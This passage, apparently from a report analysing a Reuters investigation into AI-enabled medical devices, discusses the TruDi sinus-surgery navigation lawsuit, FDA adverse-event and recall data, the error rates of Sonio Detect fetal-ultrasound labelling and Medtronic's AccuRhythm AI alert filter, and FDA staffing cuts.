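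It is also somewhat unclear whether software counts as a product under these rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes courts as reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives information or advice. But plaintiffs have increasingly argued that software built into a device is different. Fernihough has a fairly strong position on this point because TruSeg and TruPath run on a physical system that tracks physical instruments.

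A recent ruling from the same federal district may also help her. In *Fischman v. Epic Systems*, a woman alleged that a hospital's electronic records system had failed to display accurate information and that her father died as a result. Hudson (2026), writing on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, complained that the June decision gave the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, the benefit of the doubt and might extend Texas product-liability law to enterprise software. If that law can cover a records system, it should readily cover a surgical navigation system.

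The defendants can also ask the jury to assign part of the fault to Dean, even if Fernihough has not sued him. Texas juries divide fault by percentage, and a defendant generally pays only its own share unless the jury finds it more than 50% responsible. The jury might decide both that TruDi showed the wrong position and that Dean should have noticed.

Fernihough does not have to prove that AI caused her injury to win. A jury could decide that TruDi was defective because of its tracking, calibration or instructions without reaching a conclusion about machine learning. She could also lose because Acclarent was only the distributor. Either verdict would be weak evidence about the AI unless the jury answered a specific question about it.

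### Whether FDA clearance protects the companies

A Texas statute gives manufacturers and sellers a presumption in their favour if a product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the alleged risk. They get a similar presumption if a federal agency approved the product after fully considering its risks and benefits. A plaintiff can rebut the first presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. Similar rules apply to the second.

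TruDi doesn't fit either description well. Its 510(k) clearance rested on a comparison with earlier devices, not on a safety standard or a full review of risks and benefits. In *Lewis v. Johnson & Johnson* (2014), a suit over pelvic mesh, a federal judge applying Texas law decided that 510(k) clearance did not trigger the presumption. The decision does not bind the Fort Worth court, but its reasoning seems right. The case for a presumption is even weaker for the AI features, because Acclarent probably launched them without a separate clearance.

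The companies could also argue that federal law overrides, or preempts, the state claims. A 1976 federal law bars states from adding to or departing from federal safety requirements for medical devices. A jury verdict can count as a state requirement because it implies that a company's design or warning wasn't good enough. Under two US Supreme Court decisions, this argument works much better for some devices than for others.

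*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a woman who needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker wire failed. The FDA had cleared the wire through the 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the agency had checked whether the wire was equivalent to an older product and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

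*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The device had gone through premarket approval, so the company could not make changes affecting safety without the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims, because a state jury could not demand a different design from the one the FDA had approved and required the company to keep. Patients can still sue over such devices if they allege that the company broke federal rules and state law imposes a matching duty.

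Courts still dismiss cases because of this defence. *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge in Texas had found a family's claims over a heart device preempted but had given the family 28 days to amend them.

TruDi is much closer to the device in *Lohr*. Its maker could change the software and decide for itself whether the change needed a new clearance, so the FDA had not required the company to keep a design that a Texas jury might later find defective. Manufacturers have argued that *Lohr* is out of date because Congress gave safety a larger role in 510(k) reviews in 1990, after the FDA had cleared the device in that case, but most courts still follow it. In its 2020 clearance letter for TruDi, the FDA also warned that finding the device equivalent did not mean it met the law's other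 requirements.

TruDi reached the market without clinical data, but its makers are more exposed to lawsuits than if the device had gone through premarket approval.

### The records that would show whether the AI mattered

Integra denies that there is any credible evidence against TruDi or its AI. A protective order covers the material supporting Fernihough's claims, so outsiders can't tell whether Integra means that no evidence exists or is rejecting evidence that her lawyers find convincing.

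Several records could do a lot to settle the question:

1. **The software version and settings.** If TruSeg and TruPath were off or not installed on 19 May 2023, they could not have misled Dean directly. This is the cheapest thing to check and could end most of the argument about AI.
2. **The system log and any saved images.** These should show where TruDi placed the instrument just before the bleeding began. A scan taken after the injury may show where the artery was damaged. If the two locations are several millimetres apart, the tracking or registration probably failed.
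3. **The scan with its labels.** An independent radiologist could outline the carotid arteries and compare the result with TruSeg's labels. The first thing to establish is whether TruSeg labelled those arteries at all.
4. **The alert history.** If the log recorded alerts, it could show whether one sounded and how far the instrument seemed to be from the artery at the time.
5. **The instruments.** Their lot numbers would show whether any came from a recalled batch, and engineers could test their calibration if the hospital kept them.

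If the labels from the operation no longer exist, experts may be able to recreate them by running the same version of the software on the original scan. Segmentation software usually gives the same result from the same scan, so a rerun should reproduce any error. Tracking errors are much harder to recreate because they depend on where the patient, the instrument and nearby metal were during the operation.

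The Acclarent representative could be an important witness, who might remember what was on the screen, whether an alert sounded and whether Dean checked the display against a landmark. Because the representative was there, Acclarent probably learned of the injury immediately. If the company judged that TruDi might have contributed, it should have reported the injury to the FDA within weeks, and its internal complaint file should contain an account written before any lawsuit.

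Even complete records might show that a label was wrong by 2 mm but not that Dean was looking at it. Fernihough would then need his testimony or other evidence to connect the error on the screen with what he did next.

### Where the case stands

On 11 February, two days after the Reuters investigation appeared, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to settle a discovery dispute themselves. One side had asked the court to compel the other to provide evidence, and the judge warned of the dangers of failing to agree. The suit is almost certainly Fernihough's, since the court and subject match. The plaintiff claimed negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof that a company was careless.

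No public report of a later ruling, settlement or verdict had appeared by early December 2026, which is not unusual for this kind of litigation. In *Clowe et al v. Ethicon Inc et al* (2022), another device suit in the same federal district, the defendants asked in March 2021 for summary judgment (a decision without a trial). The judge ruled more than a year later and then asked both sides whether they could resolve the case without further help from the court.

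## The 1,401 reports across all AI-enabled devices

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports that the FDA received between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its list of AI-enabled devices, which then had 1,357 entries. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

A report counted toward the 1,401 if it concerned a product that uses AI in any way. The 115 are a closer count of AI failures, but that number could be too high, because a scanner that won't start may have a software problem unrelated to machine learning. It could also be too low, because people who report an accident usually describe what they saw, such as a wrong position on a screen or a missed heart rhythm, without knowing whether an algorithm was responsible.

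The 1,401 reports are a tiny share of all the medical device reports the FDA receives. Nobody has published how often people use AI-enabled devices, so the small share does not show that these devices are unusually safe.

### How the FDA decides which devices use AI

According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency builds the list mainly by searching the public summary of each authorisation and the device's classification for AI-related terms from its own glossary. The agency encourages companies to mention AI in their summaries, which would make the search more reliable.

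This method can miss a device whose summary describes what the software does without calling it AI, as well as AI that a company added after clearance without applying for a new one. Devices whose summaries the FDA has not yet published are left out until a later update. The list keeps growing. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, counted 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, so anyone who repeats the Reuters count today will start from a different set of products.

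A single AI feature can put a whole machine on the list of AI-enabled devices. The entries from 2025 include MRI scanners, X-ray systems, surgical robots and a spinal fusion system. A report of a battery failure in one of these machines counts as a report about an AI-enabled device, even if the AI worked perfectly. TruDi also combines hardware and software, and the FDA summary of version 3 lists changes to both, including sturdier cables and manual editing of the segmentation.

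Some products also appear more than once among the 1,357 entries. Philips' EPIQ ultrasound series appears five times between April and July 2025, each time with a different clearance number. Reuters did not explain how it matched reports to entries, and the method could change the total considerably. A search by product name would include reports about versions of a machine without AI. A search by clearance number would be stricter, but would miss reports that omit the number or give the wrong one.

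### Whether TruDi is on the list

Reuters did not say whether TruDi is on the list, so it is unclear whether the 1,401 reports include those about TruDi. If all of the roughly 100 later TruDi reports are included, they make up about 7% of the total. If TruDi is not on the list, the total excludes reports about the investigation's main example.

The FDA's search could have missed TruDi, because the agency cleared version 2 before Acclarent announced the AI features, and neither the public summary of version 3 nor TruDi's legal category mentions AI. This is only an inference from how the FDA makes the list. The agency says it relies "primarily" on AI-related terms, so it could have added TruDi for another reason. Looking up TruDi's two clearance numbers, K192397 and K231862, in the FDA's downloadable list would show whether the device is included.

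The answer would not change the evidence about any particular injury, because the list can include devices whose AI is switched off and omit devices whose AI is faulty.

### What researchers found in the reports

Three recent studies looked at reports about AI-enabled devices more systematically. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE with safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used clearance numbers to link listed devices to reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the reports capture the ways AI fails.

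| | Ren and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Babic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 903, authorised by August 2024 | 691, authorised by July 2023 | 823, with reports from 2010 to 2023 |
| Reports | Counted affected devices instead | 489 | 943 |
| Share involving AI | Not separated; 38 of 77 affected devices had a software problem | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Too little information | A problem for 18 of the 77 affected devices | Not assessed | 73% of reports did not show whether a health professional had reported the event |
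| Concentration | 826 devices had no report or notice | All reports concerned 36 devices | Two products had 63% of the reports |

None of the three studies gives the share of reports in which AI was at fault. Ren and colleagues came closest by sorting problems into standard international categories, but the software category covers both ordinary programs and AI. Their figures also describe devices rather than individual reports, so a device with one software complaint counts the same as a device with fifty.

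An earlier analysis did try to separate errors in the algorithm from problems with the rest of the device. It covered 266 reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to October 2021, and its researchers attributed 25 of them (9%) to the algorithm. The most common problem, in 82% of reports, was with the data going into the software, such as a faulty image from a mammography machine. According to a September 2026 review, *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of the 266 reports described actual harm.

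The 9% is close to Reuters' 8%, but the researchers judged where each problem began, while Reuters counted reports that mentioned software of any kind. One mammography device accounted for 69% of the 266 reports, so a different mix of products could easily have produced a different figure.

#### A few products dominate

Most AI-enabled devices have no reports. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 5% of the devices they studied, and Ren and colleagues found MAUDE reports for 6% of theirs. A few products can therefore account for much of the total.

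In Babic and colleagues' data, 319 reports concerned a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and 275 concerned DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. The researchers wrote that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown doesn't seem to support a figure that high, because the four largest product categories contain only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and four devices can't have more than that. Either figure makes the total a very poor guide to a typical AI-enabled device.

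A product with many reports is not necessarily worse than one with few. Some of the glucose monitor's reports described users' mistakes, including one person's use of expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that had not reached the intended staff, which could kill someone if it happened again.

Some companies also look harder for problems, so a count of reports can make them look worse than competitors that never check. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, found that the maker of RayStation, a program for planning radiotherapy, had reported small issues more than 90 times. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible errors to the FDA.

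Hardian Health also identified ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices, with no reports or recalls. They include programs that look for cancers and broken bones. The consultancy argued that the devices can't all be perfect and that people are failing to report errors. This is persuasive, since even very accurate software will sometimes miss a cancer if enough hospitals use it. But the zeros are not exact, because Hardian Health lists no reports for software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, and Babic and colleagues had found two in that category, one of them classed as an injury.

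#### Many reports are too vague or misclassified

Reports about AI-enabled devices are missing more information than device reports in general. Babic and colleagues found that 32% lacked the date of the event, compared with about 22% of all device reports, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with about 13%. The location of the event was missing from every report about an AI-enabled device and from 90% of all device reports. Researchers therefore often can't find the person who saw the problem, let alone the software settings.

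The FDA's labels for outcomes can mislead too. Both people who died in Babic and colleagues' data were using the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated that the device was not responsible. In another case, HeartFlow's analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent heart treatment. The company filed a report classed as an injury, but after investigating, it blamed a human analyst's mistake rather than the software.

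This is a problem for any claim that depends on the number of injuries. Lin and colleagues, for example, counted 30 injuries and one death among their 489 reports.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Reuters also cited an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices on the FDA AI list to the agency's recall records in November 2024. Recalls are better evidence of a fault than adverse-event reports, because the company has usually investigated the problem and has to state a reason for the recall.

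The researchers found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, or 6.3% of the total. They counted a recall that covered several devices once for each device. They attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

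A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" these numbers. That is not a denial, and others can repeat the count because the letter's recall data came from a public FDA database.

#### How early the recalls came

Companies began 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) within a year of the device's authorisation. In the letter's comparison, this share was about double the share reported for all 510(k) devices. Reuters described this as about twice the recall rate of all devices authorised under similar rules, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that AI-enabled devices are twice as likely to be recalled.

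Part of that difference could come from the devices' ages. If the FDA cleared a device in January 2024, any recall that Lee and colleagues found in November 2024 had to be early. A group with many new products will therefore tend to have a high share of early recalls. The comparison figure comes from an older study of devices the FDA reviewed between 2008 and 2017.

Using a method that allows for these differences in age, the letter also estimates that 3.4% of AI-enabled devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. About 41% of the devices recalled within five years were therefore first recalled in year one. Recalls do seem to be concentrated early, but it is less certain that the concentration is twice as strong as for other devices.

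#### Clinical validation and public companies

Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to check whether each device had been tested on data from patients. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested in prospective trials, which follow patients from the start. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

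However, trials are rare among AI-enabled devices in general. A census described by epocrates, a medical reference service, linked 34 of 1,357 authorised devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Companies may also have done tests that the public can't see, since the FDA says its summaries leave out most of what an application may contain.

The difference between public and private companies was larger. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lack of validation was also more common among their recalls, at 78% for established public companies and 97% for smaller ones, compared with 40% for private companies.

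Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. This is possible, and it resembles Donna Fernihough's allegation that Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, rushed its AI to market. But public companies probably also sell more units and more complicated machines, which gives them more chances to discover a fault. The letter's statistical model did not adjust for sales or whether a product included hardware.

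Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2% of stand-alone software. In their model, the combined products had about 4.5 times the risk of recall at any given time (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7).

Adjusting for hardware and other features also weakened the link between clinical studies and fewer recalls. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment, devices with missing study information had an estimated recall risk 39% higher than devices with a study, but the plausible range was from 16% lower to 252% higher. Testing on patients may still prevent recalls, but these data can't show how much.

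#### Why a recall is still not an AI failure

A "diagnostic or measurement error" does not have to involve software. Lin and colleagues described a recall in which badly made chemical probes caused false positives, and two in which lubricating grease left marks on MRI scans of the head. They also listed recalls for low battery life and a probe handle that could crack.

They found that software was behind 85 of their 113 recalls (75%), whereas Reuters found that only 115 of the 1,401 adverse-event reports (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One likely reason is that a company investigating a fault can trace it to the code, while a nurse who sees the screen freeze may not know why. That would mean the 115 reports understate the role of software. Companies can also find and correct software faults before anyone reports them, and one device had 27 recalls.

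Software is a much broader category than AI. The study's examples include a program that might bring up another patient's scan and systems that were slow to start. Ordinary programming mistakes could explain both. Similarly, the FDA attributed TruDi's curette recall to a software change, but nothing in the public record connects that change to machine learning.

### What a usable measure of AI-related harm would need

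*From model failure to system harm* notes that no study provides a single estimate of AI-related harm based on how often people use the devices. To produce one, the FDA or researchers would need at least three kinds of information that current reports usually lack.

A device with far fewer reports could have a much higher rate of problems if it was used much less. As an example with invented usage figures, if people used the glucose monitor ten million times, its 275 reports would amount to one in about 36,000 uses. If the remote monitoring system covered only 2,000 patients, its two reports would amount to one in 1,000 patients. Manufacturers could supply the real figures from sales records or, better, from the devices' own logs.

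A clearance number does not identify which software version a hospital was running. The FDA filed the 2023 recall of TruDi's software under the January 2020 clearance, so reports under that number could concern software from before or after the AI features were added. The problem is widespread, since *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 45% of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

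A report should record whether the AI feature was on, off or not installed, and what it displayed at the time. The count of uses would need the same split. For example, if there were a hundred reports with the AI on and ten with it off, but surgeons used the AI in ten times as many operations as they did without it, the rate of reports would be the same.

Even with all this, researchers would need a lot of data to study rare injuries. If an injury happened in one in 1,000 operations with the AI off and two in 1,000 with it on, they would need about 23,500 operations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single hospital could collect that many quickly. Surgeons might also switch the AI on for harder cases, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

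Some AI failures would never appear in individual reports, however complete. Babic and colleagues gave the example of software that estimates a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be correct, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives the same estimate for 100 people and only 30 are ill, its estimates are too high. Finding that kind of error requires comparing many predictions with patients' outcomes.

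Babic and colleagues proposed that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. These reports would help most with software whose accuracy declines as patients or hospitals change, and less with injuries like those alleged in the TruDi lawsuits, where the main question is what one system displayed at one moment.

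Hardian Health suggested an in-software button for reporting problems. If the button also attached the software version, settings and current display, it would capture much of the missing information without relying on a busy surgeon's memory. It would probably also increase the number of reports, so the devices with the best monitoring could look the most dangerous for a while.

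## Fetal ultrasound software and heart monitors said to misread patients

Reuters also described complaints about two products that do not guide surgeons. Sonio Detect labels ultrasound images of fetuses, and Medtronic's LINQ monitors sit under the skin of the chest and record abnormal heart rhythms. The complaints include no mention of injury. Both companies have published accuracy figures for their AI, which Acclarent never did for TruDi's anatomy labels. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many mistakes to expect even when the software works as designed.

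### What Sonio Detect does

During a pregnancy scan, a sonographer has to capture a set of standard views, such as a slice through the heart that shows all four chambers. Sonio Detect checks whether the set is complete. A Paris company, Sonio, developed it, and Samsung Medison, a unit of Samsung Electronics, now owns it. The FDA summary of version 2 describes the process:

1. A small program on the clinic's network sends each image from the scanner to Sonio's servers.
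2. Machine learning identifies which view the image shows and files it under that view.
3. The software checks that the right structures are present and, for some views, that others are absent. One standard view of the brain should include the thalami but not the cerebellum, for example.
4. It highlights anything missing or unconfirmed in yellow.
5. The sonographer can refile the image or change the software's findings, either during the scan or at the end.

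Sonio Detect does not look for abnormalities. Sonio has a separate program for that, Sonio Suspect, which the FDA cleared in February 2025. According to Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, Sonio tested how Sonio Suspect affected the accuracy of people reading the images.

Sonio Detect had no such study. The FDA cleared the first version on 25 July 2023, according to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect*, and version 2 on 26 April 2024, with the first version as the predicate. Sonio tested version 2 on 36,769 images that it had not used in development. The software recognised 93.7% of the views from the second and third trimesters, but it was weaker on some structures. In the first trimester, it found structures in the heart and chest 86.1% of the time. When a structure near the placenta was absent from an image, the software wrongly reported it as present about one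 time in seven.

A sonographer would therefore see mistakes regularly. If a scan includes one image of each of the 18 later views, and errors are independent, the software will fail to recognise about one view per scan and will get all 18 right in about 31% of scans.

### The complaint about wrong body parts

The report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect's algorithm was faulty and "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in the article but to June 2022 in a quotation displayed beside the text. The 2025 date is almost certainly right, because the FDA had not yet cleared any version of Sonio Detect in June 2022. Version 2 was the latest on the US market in June 2025.

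The full headline of the Reuters investigation ends with "and misidentified body parts". The only complaint in the article that fits this phrase is about software that sorts pregnancy scans. Because the headline begins with AI entering the operating room, a reader could easily think the phrase refers to a surgeon cutting into the wrong organ.

The complaint is more direct evidence about AI than anything public in the TruDi cases. Sonio Detect's main function is labelling images, and there is no magnetic tracker or surgical instrument that could have caused the error instead. Poor images or a scanner from a manufacturer other than the four whose machines Sonio tested might have contributed. But the passage Reuters quoted doesn't include how often the software was wrong, so the complaint could reflect either a serious fault or the error rate Sonio had already given the FDA.

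Samsung Medison told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything. The report does not describe any harm to a patient, but if the software marks a view as complete when the sonographer has not captured it, the scan might end without anyone having looked properly at that part of the fetus. The lack of a request from the FDA is weak evidence either way. A government spokesperson did not answer Reuters' questions about the product.

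The FDA cleared version 3 on 16 March 2026, five weeks after the Reuters investigation. The application number indicates that Sonio first applied in 2025, so the new version was not a response to the article. The summary for version 3 states that version 2 had never had a design-related recall. Version 3 can draw boxes around some structures that version 2 could only report as present or absent. It no longer detects several structures, including the kidneys and the nasal bone. Sonio did not publish a reason, but it may have found those labels unreliable or changed its priorities.

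### How Medtronic's filter works

Doctors implant LINQ monitors in people who faint for no clear reason, or who have had a stroke that atrial fibrillation (AF) might have caused. AF is an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that can cause blood clots. The monitors record the heart's electrical activity but do not treat abnormal rhythms. Medtronic sells the Reveal LINQ, which dates from 2014, and the newer LINQ II.

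These monitors produce many false alerts. Healio's *AI-based system can flag false positives for AF from implantable loop recorders* (2021) explains that they record short segments from only one view of the heart's signal, and that their settings favour catching every episode of AF over avoiding false alarms. They can also miss a heartbeat and wrongly record the gap as a pause in the heart's rhythm. An analysis described by the cardiology news outlet DAIC (2026) found that 46.8% of pause alerts were false for this reason.

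Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI tries to remove the false alerts before anyone has to read them. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, and Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, describe how it works:

1. The implanted monitor detects a possible episode of AF or a pause, using its own built-in method.
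2. It sends the recording to Medtronic's servers.
3. A neural network, trained on more than a million recordings that experts had labelled, classifies the episode as false or as true or uncertain.
4. The system hides the false episodes from the clinic and shows the rest.

Some episodes bypass the filter because they are more likely to matter. They include AF that lasts more than an hour, infrequent pauses and events that coincide with symptoms.

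AccuRhythm AI can therefore only remove alerts. If the monitor never detects an abnormal rhythm, the AI has nothing to classify and can't be at fault. The AI also doesn't affect alerts about other problems, such as a slow heartbeat. Its typical error is to hide a real episode of AF or a real pause. Medtronic's *Indications, safety, and warnings* cautions that the system may wrongly classify a true episode as false and suppress it.

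The FDA cleared the filter for LINQ II on 11 June 2021 and for Reveal LINQ on 5 April 2023. According to the public FDA summary for Reveal LINQ, the filter met all of Medtronic's criteria, but the summary includes neither the criteria nor the results. Because the AI runs on Medtronic's servers, Medtronic could later apply it to every Reveal LINQ in the United States, including those already implanted.

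### How a small loss becomes missed events

Medtronic has published its own results in Medtronic (2021), Medtronic (2023) and *AccuRhythm AI algorithms*. Katapadi and colleagues give a more precise figure for the true AF alerts that the second version kept.

| | LINQ II, first version | LINQ II, second version | Reveal LINQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False AF alerts removed | 74.1% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| True AF alerts kept | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
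| False pause alerts removed | 97.4% | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| True pause alerts kept | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The 100% figure for pauses comes from a test of 2,766 episodes, some of which were false alerts. Even if all of them had been real pauses, a perfect score could not rule out a miss rate of about one in 900.

For AF, the loss is small but not zero. Suppose that a group of clinics receives 10,000 AF alerts and that 2,000 of them are real. The proportion is invented, but the rest follows from Medtronic's figures:

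| | No filter | LINQ II, second version | Reveal LINQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts that staff see | 8,000 | 944 | 840 |
| True alerts that staff see | 2,000 | 1,984 | 1,964 |
| True alerts hidden | 0 | 16 | 36 |

With LINQ II, the filter saves staff from reading 7,056 false alerts but hides 16 real ones. At 11.3 minutes per alert, an estimate used by Katapadi and colleagues, it saves about 1,330 hours of work, or 83 hours for each real alert hidden. This could easily be worthwhile, because people reading thousands of false alarms also make mistakes. If they overlooked just 1% of the real alerts in an unfiltered list, they would miss 20.

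A hidden alert also doesn't necessarily mean a missed diagnosis, because AF often recurs and a later episode may get through. Long episodes bypass the filter altogether. But the errors may be concentrated in certain patients. If something unusual in a patient's signal causes the algorithm to make an error once, it could do so repeatedly.

Other filters also remove some real alerts along with the false ones. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* tested a filter from the company Implicity on 879 episodes. The filter removed 215 of 283 false alerts and 7 of 516 real ones. If Medtronic's AF figures for LINQ II applied to the same mix of alerts, its filter would remove about 250 false alerts and about four real ones.

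Studies of AccuRhythm AI in ordinary clinics have measured how much work it saves but not what it misses. Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 LINQ II patients with 13,211 patients whose monitors had no such filter, and found that the LINQ II patients had 58.5% fewer alerts that needed no action. Medtronic paid the paper's open-access fee and employed two of its authors. Alexander and colleagues followed 445 patients in Scotland, nearly all with Reveal LINQ, after their hospitals switched the filter on. It hid 1,007 of 3,516 alerts, or 29%. Medtronic advertises an 85% reduction in false alerts for this model. The Scottish figure is far lower partly because the 3,516 included real alerts and others that the filter doesn't handle. The researchers did not assess what happened to the patients afterwards.

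### The sixteen complaints about LINQ monitors

Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA alleging that Medtronic's AI-assisted monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that its review of all 16 found that the device had missed only one abnormal event and that no patient was harmed. It also said that some of the incidents involved the display of data, not the AI, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each.

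Medtronic's account is plausible, because a monitor can appear to miss an event for many reasons unrelated to AI. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitoring Systems* (2021) reports that after a partial electrical reset, some LINQ II monitors could no longer detect pauses or a slow heartbeat, even though those functions still appeared to be on. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic LINQ II* (2021), apparently about the same fault, gives 14 May 2021 as the start of the recall, four weeks before the agency first cleared the AI. Lost connections are another possible reason. In the Scottish study, 104 of the 445 patients were intermittently disconnected from remote monitoring.

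But Medtronic's categories could still include AI errors. If the filter hid a real episode, a doctor who expected to see it might report that the monitor had missed it. The company could then classify the problem as a display issue or as confusion about where to look. A display that confuses several doctors may also need fixing, whether or not it involves AI. Even for the one event that Medtronic accepts, the company did not tell Reuters whether the implanted monitor failed to detect it or the AI hid it. The original recording and the AI's classification would show which happened in each of the 16 cases.

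The small number of complaints is not much reassurance either. If 100,000 LINQ II patients each had one real AF alert in a year, a filter that kept 99.2% of them would hide about 800. Hardly any would lead to a report, because the clinic would not know about the hidden alert.

### Who can catch the mistake

The three products differ most in how easily someone can notice an error before it does harm.

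| | TruDi | Sonio Detect | LINQ with AccuRhythm AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could notice | The surgeon | The sonographer, then the doctor who reads the scan | Possibly nobody, unless the patient has symptoms or a clinician checks the monitor directly |
| Time to notice | Often seconds | Minutes during the scan, or longer when the doctor reads it | Days to months |
| Possible cost | Damage to an artery, an eye or the brain | A repeat scan or a missed abnormality | Delayed treatment, and in the worst case a stroke or a dangerous fall |

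A surgeon using TruDi has the least time to recover from a mistake, but can also check the endoscope. Sonio Detect's mistakes are the easiest to fix, because the image and its label appear together and the sonographer can correct the label while the patient is still there. This only works if the sonographer keeps checking. Someone who has come to rely on the software may look only at the items in yellow and miss a view that it has wrongly marked as complete.

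With LINQ, the clinic has no label to correct, because the filter is meant to keep the recording off the screen. Doctors would have to review a sample of the hidden alerts to find out how many were real. Reading a random 100 of the Scottish hospitals' 1,007 hidden alerts would take about 20 hours. Even if all 100 were false, up to about 3% of the hidden alerts, or roughly 30 episodes, could still be real.

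## The FDA's capacity to review and monitor AI devices

A clinic can't easily notice an alert that Medtronic's software has hidden, and a sonographer can't know how often Sonio Detect is wrong at other hospitals. The FDA can ask companies for such information, but it needs staff with the expertise to know what to ask for. Five current and former FDA scientists who reviewed AI devices told Reuters that the agency had become less able to handle the large number of new ones. Staff cuts had begun in early 2025 under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign within the Trump administration.

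### The two units that lost AI specialists

The FDA began hiring more AI scientists around 2022, and by early 2025 the Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability, part of the agency's laboratory office, had about 40 people. The division's staff tried to "break" the models inside devices by running them in a variety of clinical situations and checking whether their performance got worse over time. For a program like TruSeg, this could mean giving it scans from several makes of scanner, or scans of patients who had already had sinus surgery, to see when its labels were wrong.

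The scientists also advised the officials who made the decisions. One former employee told Reuters that some senior regulators had "no idea how these technologies work" and that the team sat with them to explain why a product seemed safe or unsafe.

The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which had about 30 staff, wrote policy on AI devices. According to the FDA insiders, about 15 of the division's 40 AI scientists lost their jobs or chose to leave, and the center lost about a third of its staff.

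Early counts of the losses differed widely. Fierce Biotech's *FDA works to reverse layoffs, rehire lost staff* cited a report that the February 2025 layoffs had removed only three people from the digital health office, and that the FDA rehired two of them about a week later, along with some reviewers of AI imaging software. Radiology Business' *Imaging industry lobbying group criticizes FDA staffing cuts* put the initial losses at 10 of 40 imaging reviewers and another 40 people on a team tied to AI research. An AI expert who had lost their job told BioPharma Dive that about half of their division was gone. Although the Reuters figures rely on unnamed insiders, they are probably the best guide to the lasting loss because they came a year later and include people who left by choice.

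AI specialists were especially exposed because the first layoffs mostly affected probationary employees, who have fewer legal protections. Probationary employees are in their first year or two of government service, though some have served longer and recently changed jobs. Quentin Moore, who reviewed AI software, wrote on LinkedIn that he had joined the imaging software team almost three years before losing his job, according to RAPS's *Firing of FDA probationary staff*.

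Staff continued to leave the FDA after the layoffs. Aguilar (2025) reported for the health news outlet STAT in December that Jessica Paulsen, acting deputy director of the Digital Health Center of Excellence, was leaving after 15 years at the agency.

### How much more work reviewers had

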